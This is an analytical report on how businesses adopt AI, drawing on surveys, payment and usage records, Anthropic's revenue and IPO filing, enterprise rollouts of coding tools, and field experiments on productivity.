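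Eurostat asks firms why they don't use AI only if they have considered it and decided against it. These firms made up 11.1 percent of enterprises in 2025, according to BCCI, the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. About 19 percent of them, or 2.09 percent of all EU businesses, gave a lack of usefulness as a reason. Euronews (2026) inferred from the 2.09 percent figure that most businesses understand AI's value, but a firm that thinks AI is irrelevant has probably never considered using it, so the figure leaves it out.

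The answers suggest that firms start using AI when they think it is relevant to their business, and that skills, old systems and privacy then determine how much they use it. Both theories can therefore be right about different firms. Simplifying procurement would do little for the barber but might do a lot for a large insurer that already uses AI for marketing.

Few firms seem to regard the law as an outright barrier to using AI, but professional and legal resistance can still matter. Rules that reserve particular acts to licensed people limit what a firm can do with AI, yet the firm still counts as an adopter if it uses AI for other work. For example, a therapist in Illinois who uses AI for notes counts as a user, even though state law forbids using it for therapy.

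### The same age as the personal computer

People who sell or study AI often say that it is spreading faster than any earlier technology. JPMorganChase, for example, writes of "an unprecedented speed of diffusion" in a report on small businesses. People who make this claim often compare ChatGPT's sign-ups with sales of machines that cost thousands of dollars.

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey, compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. To make the comparison fairer, they asked individuals about AI in much the same way as the Census Bureau had once asked about computers and the internet. They counted from the first mass-market product for personal computers (the IBM PC in 1981) and generative AI (ChatGPT in late 2022), and from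 the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet. They found that by August 2024, overall use of generative AI had grown faster than use of either earlier technology, but use at work had grown only about as fast as it had for the personal computer.

AI has since moved ahead of the PC at work too. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41 percent of workers used generative AI on the job. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release, about 25 percent used a computer at work. If anything, this comparison understates AI's lead, because the 1984 figure includes people using terminals connected to older, larger machines. But employers in 1984 had to buy computers, while workers in 2025 already had devices that could run a chatbot. Much of AI's lead therefore comes from the computers and networks already in place.

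In Eurostat's surveys of firms, cloud computing was on course to take about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. AI would take 16 years at its average pace from 2021 to 2025, and about nine at its pace in 2025. The American series also implies roughly nine years. That would be very fast for business software, but hospitals adopted electronic records at a similar pace when the government paid them to.

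### What the surveys miss

Two businesses can both use AI but in very different ways. The economist Goldschlag contrasts one whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. Counting the hours workers spend using AI helps measure chatbot use, because a person has to be present, but it helps much less with agents. An engineer can spend two minutes giving an agent instructions and leave it to work all night, and a survey that counts hours would record only the two minutes.

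Employees also have reasons to hide their use of AI, and early workplace surveys found a good deal of use without managers' approval or knowledge. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives themselves now report high use. Hidden use could matter more in organisations that ban chatbots, where the manager who completes the survey may sincerely report that no one uses AI.

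AI inside other products is even harder to count. A shop may not know that it uses AI if its accounting program sorts receipts with a language model. Only 22 percent of people in the household survey felt that they controlled when they were using AI. As software companies add AI to products that firms already own, use could rise a lot while survey answers barely change. Records of card payments for AI don't rely on people's memory, but they also miss this kind of use, because the shop pays only for its accounting program.

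The business surveys are worst at measuring how far new firms are replacing existing ones. The Census Bureau surveys only businesses with employees and renews its sample once a year. If AI let one person run a company that would once have needed 20 staff, the survey would omit that company, no matter how many customers it took from the firms surveyed.

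## What usage and spending records show about deployment

Payment records, product logs and suppliers' accounts capture purchases and use as they happen, so they don't depend on what a survey respondent knows or remembers. Payment records show which firms pay for AI and whom they pay, and product logs show what people ask a model to do. Suppliers' accounts show how much customers spend and what share comes from a few of them.

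However, each kind of record covers only one company's customers. A card company's records cover the firms that use its cards, and an AI supplier's records cover the people who use its models. Neither would show a hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers. These records are mostly evidence about how AI is used, but they are also evidence about who controls it when they show how easily customers can leave a supplier.

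### Firms that pay for AI

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for paying invoices, so it can tell when a customer buys from an AI company. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI in September 2026. That is about twice the Census Bureau's figure of 24.6 percent for early October.

The size of Ramp's customers can't explain the difference, because only 41 percent of even the largest firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI. A more likely reason is that firms that choose a young finance company over their bank's card are also more willing to try new software. Ramp's customers also include many technology start-ups, and the index counts a whole firm as an AI user if one employee puts a $20 subscription on a company card. But the index leaves out free tools and AI built into other software,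 which the Census Bureau's survey can include. Ramp's customers are therefore probably even further ahead of the economy than the two figures suggest.

The sample is more useful for comparing groups of firms than for estimating overall adoption. Adoption varies much more by industry than by firm size. Software companies, publishers and other information businesses are the most likely to pay for AI, followed closely by finance and insurance, while hotels and restaurants are the least likely. Large and medium-sized firms are adopting faster than small ones, which is further evidence against Andreessen's claim that small businesses are ahead. However, a small business that uses only free chatbots wouldn't appear in these records.

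Ramp's data also show how quickly the most popular supplier can change. OpenAI's share of paying businesses levelled off late in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic became the supplier with the most paying businesses among those Ramp tracks. Firms can pay both, so Anthropic may have gained customers without OpenAI losing any.

### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymous records of activity on its own platforms and scales them up to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

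Microsoft's latest AI adoption report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates was above 70 percent and Singapore was at 64.3 percent, while the United States ranked 21st at 33.0 percent. A survey two years earlier had already found 40 percent of American adults using generative AI, so the American figure is probably too low, and Microsoft's data may be more reliable for trends than for levels.

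Two earlier reports, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), give the figures for richer and poorer countries, which Microsoft calls the Global North and the Global South:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
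| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Poorer countries are also falling slightly further behind in the ratio of users to non-users, which grew by about 23 percent in the North over these periods and about 18 percent in the South. There are only three readings, however. The widening gap alone wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign, since the gap between small and large European firms also widened while they seemed to be on the same curve.

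OpenAI's records seem to show the opposite. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists from OpenAI and several universities, found that use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both findings can be true. If use rises from 2 to 6 percent in a poor country and from 25 to 35 percent in a rich one, it grows much faster in the poor country, but the gap widens from 23 to 29 percentage points.

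Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, found that use was converging among American states but remained uneven across countries. People in Mississippi and Massachusetts pay the same price, write in the same language and mostly have the same laws. Countries differ in all these respects and in internet access, which plausibly keeps the gap open. Better models can remove some of these differences. Microsoft credits improved language abilities with helping adoption in Japan, where the share of users rose from 22.5 to 24.7 percent in one quarter.

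### What people use AI for

Claude's users are unusually interested in programming. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that software engineering was by far the leading use in almost every US state and almost every country. In January, it reported more than 3,000 kinds of work task in the Claude app, but the ten most common tasks, mostly related to coding, accounted for 24 percent of conversations.

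In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, only about 4 percent of messages concerned programming, while practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent. By June 2025, 73 percent of messages had nothing to do with work. Someone who had only one product's logs would think either that AI was mainly a tool for programmers (from Claude's) or that programmers hardly used it (from ChatGPT's). ChatGPT's logs also omit programmers who reach OpenAI's models through other products.

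Both companies have tried to measure how often people hand over whole tasks. Anthropic distinguishes automation, where Claude does the task, from augmentation, where the user learns, asks for feedback or works on the task with Claude. In the January report, augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations in the app. Automation still dominated among requests sent by customers' own software, as expected when no person is there to discuss the answer. In about 40 percent of all ChatGPT messages and 56 percent of work messages, users asked the model to produce something.

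These shares don't show a steady move towards delegation, but data from the app is becoming less useful for detecting one, because people who want an AI to finish a long job can now use an agent such as Claude Code or, for office work, Claude Cowork. The June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) therefore reports chat and Cowork separately from requests sent by customers' software, and adds a survey of users. Respondents said AI could do more of their work than the logs for their occupation suggested, and more than 35 percent predicted that within a year it would be able to do most of their work. This suggests that something other than capability limits use, contrary to Patel's view, but the respondents already use AI and may overrate it.

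### Anthropic's revenue

Amodei's description of Anthropic's growth, from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025, refers to the annualised rate at the end of each year. This rate multiplies recent revenue to show what a full year at the same pace would bring in. Actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, because most of the growth came late in the year. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives the annualised rate up to May 2026, and the research firm Sacra gives later estimates in Sacra's *Anthropic*:

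| Date | Annualised revenue | Average monthly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 25% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 20% |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 39% |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | about 18% |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion | about 7% |

Revenue could still end 2026 about ten times higher than a year earlier, but most of that growth came before June. Growth of 7 percent a month would slightly more than double revenue in a year.

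Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue had grown 144 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, so use of the models grew somewhat faster than revenue.

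The effect of falling prices could become much larger. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If every customer switched, they would have to run 67 percent more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same. Revenue growth could therefore slow even as use surges. A shortage of computing power may also have limited sales, since Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity during the quarter.

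### How many customers the revenue represents

About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. They provided 74 percent of its revenue, averaging $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, averaging about $230 each. Slack, which also began with individual users, had only 575 customers above $100,000 five years after its launch.

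Anthropic still depends heavily on a few buyers, though less than before. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), and some investors guessed that they were the coding products Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10 percent of revenue, but the five largest together provided about a quarter. Their share was 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half if the same five were the largest throughout.

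The number of customers is a poor measure of the number of users. A coding product that resells Claude is a single customer but may serve millions of programmers. Revenue may also include payments from competitors trying to catch up by training their own models on Claude's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue for the nine months, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation.

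Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers using AI more. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times the figure a year earlier. If the two figures cover similar periods and customers, about three quarters of revenue came from customers already paying Anthropic the previous autumn. In the survey data, adoption was far ahead of intensity of use, but intensity is now rising very fast among Anthropic's customers.

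Deployment is rising from a low level. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these payments made up less than 0.1 percent of the companies' total expenses in the third quarter. Rijo reports that enterprise plan users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month. That is less than $900 a year, or about 1 percent of a $90,000 office salary at most.

Revenue from coding is harder to separate. In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion, about 18 percent of the company's $14 billion total. That figure excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' products, and coding probably accounted for far more of the total. If most programmers at large companies soon have a tool like Claude Code, further growth will have to come from heavier use by each of them or from other occupations.

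Customers can also leave quickly. Many contracts let them reduce or end their use with little or no notice, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than three months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Sacra relays a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. So far, wide use of Claude has not given Anthropic the kind of control over customers that Microsoft gained from Office.

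Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing and other purchases, about half of it due before 2031. That half averages around $105 billion a year, about a third more than the company's annualised revenue in October. Anthropic is evidently counting on further growth, but these contracts require far less than the trillion dollars in annual revenue that Amodei discussed with Patel.

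### A coding tool enters a large company

AI coding tools have made the early part of an enterprise sale faster. Adoption usually starts with one programmer, who installs a tool such as Claude Code on a laptop and tries it on a small bug. This takes minutes and costs as little as $20 a month. The trial is also much more informative than trials of earlier business software were, because the programmer can see by the afternoon whether the tool has fixed the bug.

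The company's security and legal staff then want to know where its code will go, whether the supplier will train models on it, and who is responsible if the tool copies someone else's work. Improving the model doesn't resolve these questions. Suppliers have shortened this stage by selling through companies that customers already use. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a firm can often buy Claude under an existing contract. Microsoft Teams had the same advantage because customers already used Office. Selling this way speeds up adoption but strengthens the cloud companies' position, because they collect a fee on the sale and also rent computers to Anthropic.

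Budget approval may have become harder because an agent's cost depends on how much text it reads and writes. A company that buys 3,000 subscriptions at $100 a month knows it will spend $3.6 million a year. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, costs $4 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $20 per million of output. If an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 to complete a task, the task costs $24 before any discount for repeated input. Two such tasks a day for each of 3,000 programmers would cost $36 million over 250 working days, and ten a day would cost $180 million.

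Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies as entering a phase of "sticker shock". It cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. Savings just under 10 percent could still be valuable, but finance departments now have a reason to question AI spending. These worries evidently didn't stop spending from growing, since Anthropic's revenue nearly quadrupled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

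Permissions have also become harder to settle as the tools have improved. Early coding assistants suggested the next line, and the programmer decided whether to keep it. An agent can edit hundreds of files, run commands and connect to other systems, so someone must decide what it may change without asking. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may act in unintended ways. Each new ability can require another decision about access, which delays use of the features that make the new models more valuable.

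The company then extends the tool from a trial group to everyone. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025), written by Zoominfo's own engineers, describes a four-phase rollout to more than 400 developers. The developers accepted 33 percent of the tool's suggestions, and 72 percent said they were satisfied with it. The consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that figure doesn't show how many use it.

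Microsoft's experience with Copilot, the AI assistant it sells for Office, shows that a strong sales channel isn't enough for wide adoption. By January 2026 it had sold 15 million Copilot subscriptions, equal to about 3 percent of its more than 450 million commercial Office users. Unlike Teams, Copilot cost extra. Use has grown quickly since, though growth rates can sound more impressive than the totals behind them. In October, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reported a more than fivefold rise in daily users and a move from experiments to core business processes. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of Copilot customers actively using pay-as-you-go credits rose more than 75 percent in a quarter.

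### Why programmers came first

Programmers can easily check an AI's work by running the code, and many companies already have automatic tests that show within minutes whether a change has broken something. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a program, lets them undo a mistake. At most companies a colleague also reviews each change before it goes live, so an AI's code can go through the same checks as a person's.

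Code is also unusually accessible. A program's files sit in one place as text, whereas a sales manager's knowledge of a customer may be spread across emails, phone calls and memory. Programmers can often install their own tools, and most programming requires no license. AI developers also employ many programmers, so they use their own products and notice faults immediately.

Most other office work lacks some of these advantages. A lawyer can't run a contract to see if it works, and a payroll clerk can't easily undo 10,000 wrong payments. Accounting is in between, since the books must balance but balanced books can still contain a wrong judgement.

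Anthropic says people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its release. This is some evidence that other occupations won't lag far behind programming, but Anthropic had many more customers to offer Cowork to. Its annualised revenue was about nine times higher when it released Cowork in January 2026 than at the end of 2024, shortly before Claude Code appeared. Cowork's users may also include many programmers. If other work lacks what made programming easy, organisations will probably let AI draft documents quickly but take much longer to let it send them.

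### Unapproved use and the bans of 2023

Many employees began using chatbots before their employers had a policy. In early 2023 Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, examined activity by 1.6 million workers and found that 11 percent of the data they pasted into ChatGPT was confidential. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. Samsung banned chatbots on company devices that May, after engineers uploaded internal source code. Several other banks and Apple introduced restrictions around the same time.

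Most of these bans lasted only until companies obtained better terms. In August 2023 OpenAI released a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train its models on customers' data. JPMorgan began giving staff its own portal to AI models in the summer of 2024 and extended it to about 200,000 of them within a year. One of the most heavily regulated companies in the world thus went from restriction to mass access in around two years. This fits well with Amodei's account of how banks adopt AI, although giving staff access to a chatbot is a much smaller change than letting AI approve loans.

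Employees may start using AI at work without waiting for permission. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. A 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA found that 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription, while workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal AI tools for work. That report relied on a small number of interviews and questionnaires, so its percentages are rough.

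Unapproved use helps AI tools spread, as free trials helped Dropbox, because managers eventually learn which tools employees want. But it remains limited because employees can't give a chatbot access to the company's records. Bans therefore did little to stop people from trying AI and probably did more to delay uses that need those records.

### Engineers inside the customer

In 2026 AI companies began taking on the later stages themselves. In May, Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and OpenAI launched its own deployment company with more than $4 billion in funding. Both new companies place engineers inside customers' organisations to connect models to internal systems and redesign work around the models. Anthropic has also committed an initial $100 million to train and support consulting firms that do similar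 work.

These investments suggest that the suppliers see integration as an important limit on their sales. If an AI could start work at a firm as easily as the skilled employee in Patel's argument, the firm wouldn't need another company's engineers to integrate it. But the work is partly organisational. For example, somebody has to find out that two departments keep conflicting customer lists and persuade one of them to change. Even a very capable model may not manage this without any authority in the firm.

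The clearest time savings so far are in trying a product and in the technical part of integration, where AI speeds up some of the engineers' work by reading old software and writing the code that connects it to a new system. Purchasing has sped up mainly because of existing contracts rather than better models. Companies rarely publish how long each stage took, but there is little sign that AI has shortened decisions about budgets, access to records or who does which job, and agents have made decisions about budgets and access more complicated.

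A supplier's engineers could also make it harder for rivals to win its customers. A firm that now sends its requests to Claude can send them to another model next month, but once Anthropic's staff have rebuilt the firm's claims process around Claude, switching may mean repeating much of that work. If models learn to do more of the integration, each new customer should need fewer engineers, and it should be cheaper for rivals to move existing customers to their own models.

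## What field experiments show about removing barriers

Firms that pay for AI or bring in a supplier's engineers differ in other ways from firms that do neither, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to find out what holds the others back. Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers choose by lot who gets access to AI, training or examples of its use. Removing some friction should raise use and output if friction is the main obstacle, but should achieve little if Patel is right that delay is a sign of missing capability. The trials measure how much people use AI and what they gain from it, and only a few bear on who controls it.

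### Copilot in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft's Copilot at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, and it gave out at least 50 of them at random. Half of the 7,137 workers received Copilot for six months, and the other half did not. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, and its software recorded how the workers spent their time.

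More than 90 percent of the workers with access tried Copilot, but on average they used it in only 41 percent of weeks. The share of workers using it each week peaked at 55 percent at the start and settled at about 37 percent. Use depended more on the employer than on anything else the researchers could measure. At one firm, workers used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks on average, and at another in 75 percent. The employer explained about 26 percent of the variation between workers, compared with about 12 percent for their earlier work habits and 5 percent for their industry. The researchers couldn't see what the high-use firms did differently, though they suggest training and management as possible reasons.

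Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 1.7), an average that includes people who hardly used it. To estimate the saving for regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the researchers in effect divided 1.3 hours by the increase of about 36 percentage points in regular use that access caused. This gave 3.6 hours, or 31 percent of email time. The method assumes that occasional users saved no time, so 3.6 hours is too high if they saved some.

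Workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it can write summaries and list follow-up tasks. Yet they spent about five minutes more in meetings each week, a difference that could be due to chance. They also replied to as many email threads as before and completed about as many documents. The average saving of 1.3 hours is only 3 percent of a 40-hour week, which executives could easily overlook. This may be one reason nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity.

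Dillon and colleagues think meetings stayed the same because changing them takes agreement. A worker can decide alone to read a summary instead of a long email thread, but can't shorten the weekly team meeting alone. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people may also respond to better meetings by moving more work into them, so the time freed and the time added could cancel out. That seems less likely, because the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed either.

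The results for documents fit the first explanation less neatly. Regular users finished documents with several authors 25 percent sooner, saving about three days, but were no faster with documents they wrote alone. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because each author can use Copilot to follow colleagues' edits without asking anyone. The trial did not test what happens when a whole team has the tool. Only about 12 percent of the median worker's close colleagues also had access, and even in the half of the sample with more colleagues on Copilot, the average was 37 percent.

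AI can replace some coordination when people start a task from scratch. Lakhani (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, reports an experiment with nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who developed product ideas in one-day workshops. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs working without it. In an ordinary office, pairs already have their own meetings and division of labour, and giving one person an AI licence doesn't change these arrangements.

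### Kenyan businesses and start-ups

Small firms have fewer meetings to rearrange, but their owners may have nobody to ask for advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs that ran for several months in 2023. A randomly chosen group of them received a business assistant built on GPT-4. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no statistically clear effect on average revenue or profit.

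The average combined a gain of just over 15 percent among businesses that were doing well before the trial with a loss of about 8 percent among those doing badly, according to a Harvard working paper by Otis and colleagues. At those rates, a strong business that earned twice as much as a weak one would earn about two and a half times as much after both used the assistant. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they picked different suggestions and carried them out differently. Access was therefore not the main thing the weaker businesses lacked. However, a better adviser might have steered them away from bad choices, so GPT-4's limitations may explain some of their losses.

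The strongest evidence that missing knowledge is a barrier comes from start-ups. *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports on 515 start-ups in a programme that lasted about two months. Every firm received frontier models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. One firm in the programme replaced a chain of dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection with linked AI modules.

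The firms that saw the examples found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other firms, mostly in strategy and product development. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment and no more labour than the others. The researchers call the obstacle the "mapping problem", the difficulty of finding where in a firm AI creates value.

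The revenue gain is less certain than the increase in AI uses. In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered revenue as a secondary outcome, after the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which is only about 26 firms in each group, so a few successes could account for much of the difference. Some of these firms were tiny, including one that went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers. The firms reported their own uses of AI, and those that had just studied examples may have been better at recognising them. The registered measures of demand for labour and capital were founders' expectations, so the trial is weak evidence about how many people such firms will eventually hire.

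Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Patel's argument, because both groups had the same models and technical help and one still did much better. It is consistent with Patel's narrower claim that AI cannot yet do most of what an employee does, since a start-up can gain a great deal from a tool that handles a fifth of its work.

Both trials widened the spread between firms. In Kenya, the businesses already ahead gained and the others lost. Among the start-ups, more firms reached very high revenue, but those ahead at the beginning did not gain more than the rest, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the paper.

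Training people to use AI can also raise their performance without teaching them much they can apply without it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested 573 consultants on data science problems outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored higher than the others on all three tasks, though below expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. A firm that uses AI to move staff into unfamiliar work may therefore have to keep buying it, though the firm could still switch suppliers.

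### Programmers with old and new models

Programmers face fewer barriers to using AI than most office workers, so disappointing results are more likely to reflect the model's limitations. Early trials were encouraging. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises a laboratory experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8 percent faster. In three field experiments it also covers, 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with AI, with a wide margin of error of roughly 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained more.

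The gap between laboratory and field results is unsurprising. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that a laboratory experiment isolates a tool's effect under controlled conditions, while a field trial captures what people do in their actual jobs. People at work have to discover which tasks suit the tool, whereas everyone in a laboratory is given one that does.

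METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an interval of 2 to 39 percent, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The result was unusual even then. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that most controlled experiments showed faster work, while a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking AI output.

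That finding is now out of date, and METR had trouble updating it because developers had come to like AI too much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

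Both estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten tasks AI saves 27 hours out of 110, or about 25 percent, but if the developer withholds the tenth, the trial finds a saving of 10 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, is consistent with this effect.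 It estimates an overall saving of 6 percent, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit.

Studies of later tools suggest larger gains but use weaker methods. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of its own technical staff using Claude Code in January. An AI judge estimated how long the tasks would have taken without help, which implied that the seven employees worked 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, since people choose Claude Code for tasks that suit it and may use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimates of the change in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise much less than speed, for example when a researcher quickly builds a dashboard that the project hardly needs.

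A new trial design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and because nobody worked without AI, it measures the benefit of a better model rather than of AI as a whole. Participants also didn't need procurement approval to use the models, so the pilot is good evidence that model quality still limited what people could do.

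Tests of whole jobs point to the same limit. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

Organisation also limits what firms gain from AI in programming. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes were sent back for correction. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) likewise describes developers whose code output grew much more than the amount of software they released. These firms chose when to adopt, so the evidence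 is weaker than a trial's. Poor code could also be causing the extra review work, in which case a better model would relieve a bottleneck that looks organisational.

### Markets, time and stronger models

In a trial, a transfer of business can look like growth. Suppose ten of a town's 100 shops get AI, and each raises its sales from $100 to $120 by taking customers from the other 90. Sales at those 90 shops fall to about $98 each, so comparing the two groups suggests that AI raises sales by 23 percent. If all 100 shops then get AI, total sales stay the same. Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran trials with millions of users and products on an online retail platform. Trials that large can reveal small effects on sales, but part of any gain could be a transfer if products with and without AI compete for the same shoppers.

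Studies of a whole market usually have to do without randomisation. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese shopping platform that in 2024 offered AI tools to every seller, free for a month and then for about $14 a month. They compared sellers who adopted the tools with similar sellers who didn't. Among sellers with annual sales below about $700,000, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, and the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. In the product categories where buyers and sellers had found it hardest to learn about each other, existing firms sold more and new firms entered. The researchers conclude that AI enlarged the market. More ambitious sellers may have adopted the tools sooner, which would make the 51.6 percent estimate too high, although a second statistical method gave similar results.

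The platform brought the benefits of AI to thousands of small sellers, which access alone did not do in Kenya. This was probably because the platform built the tools into software the sellers already used and chose the uses for them. It also held the models, the data and the marketplace, so the sellers depended on one company for nearly everything.

Trials are also short. Six months was too little time for large companies to redesign their work around Copilot, and the start-ups managed it in two months partly because they had few old procedures to replace. If AI follows the pattern of factory electrification, most of the gain would arrive long after such trials end. Trials also leave out those most determined to resist. The firms in the Copilot trial had asked to buy it, and researchers can't suspend a licensing law for half the lawyers in a state, so the trials can't test the overwhelming-force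 thesis where it is most doubtful.

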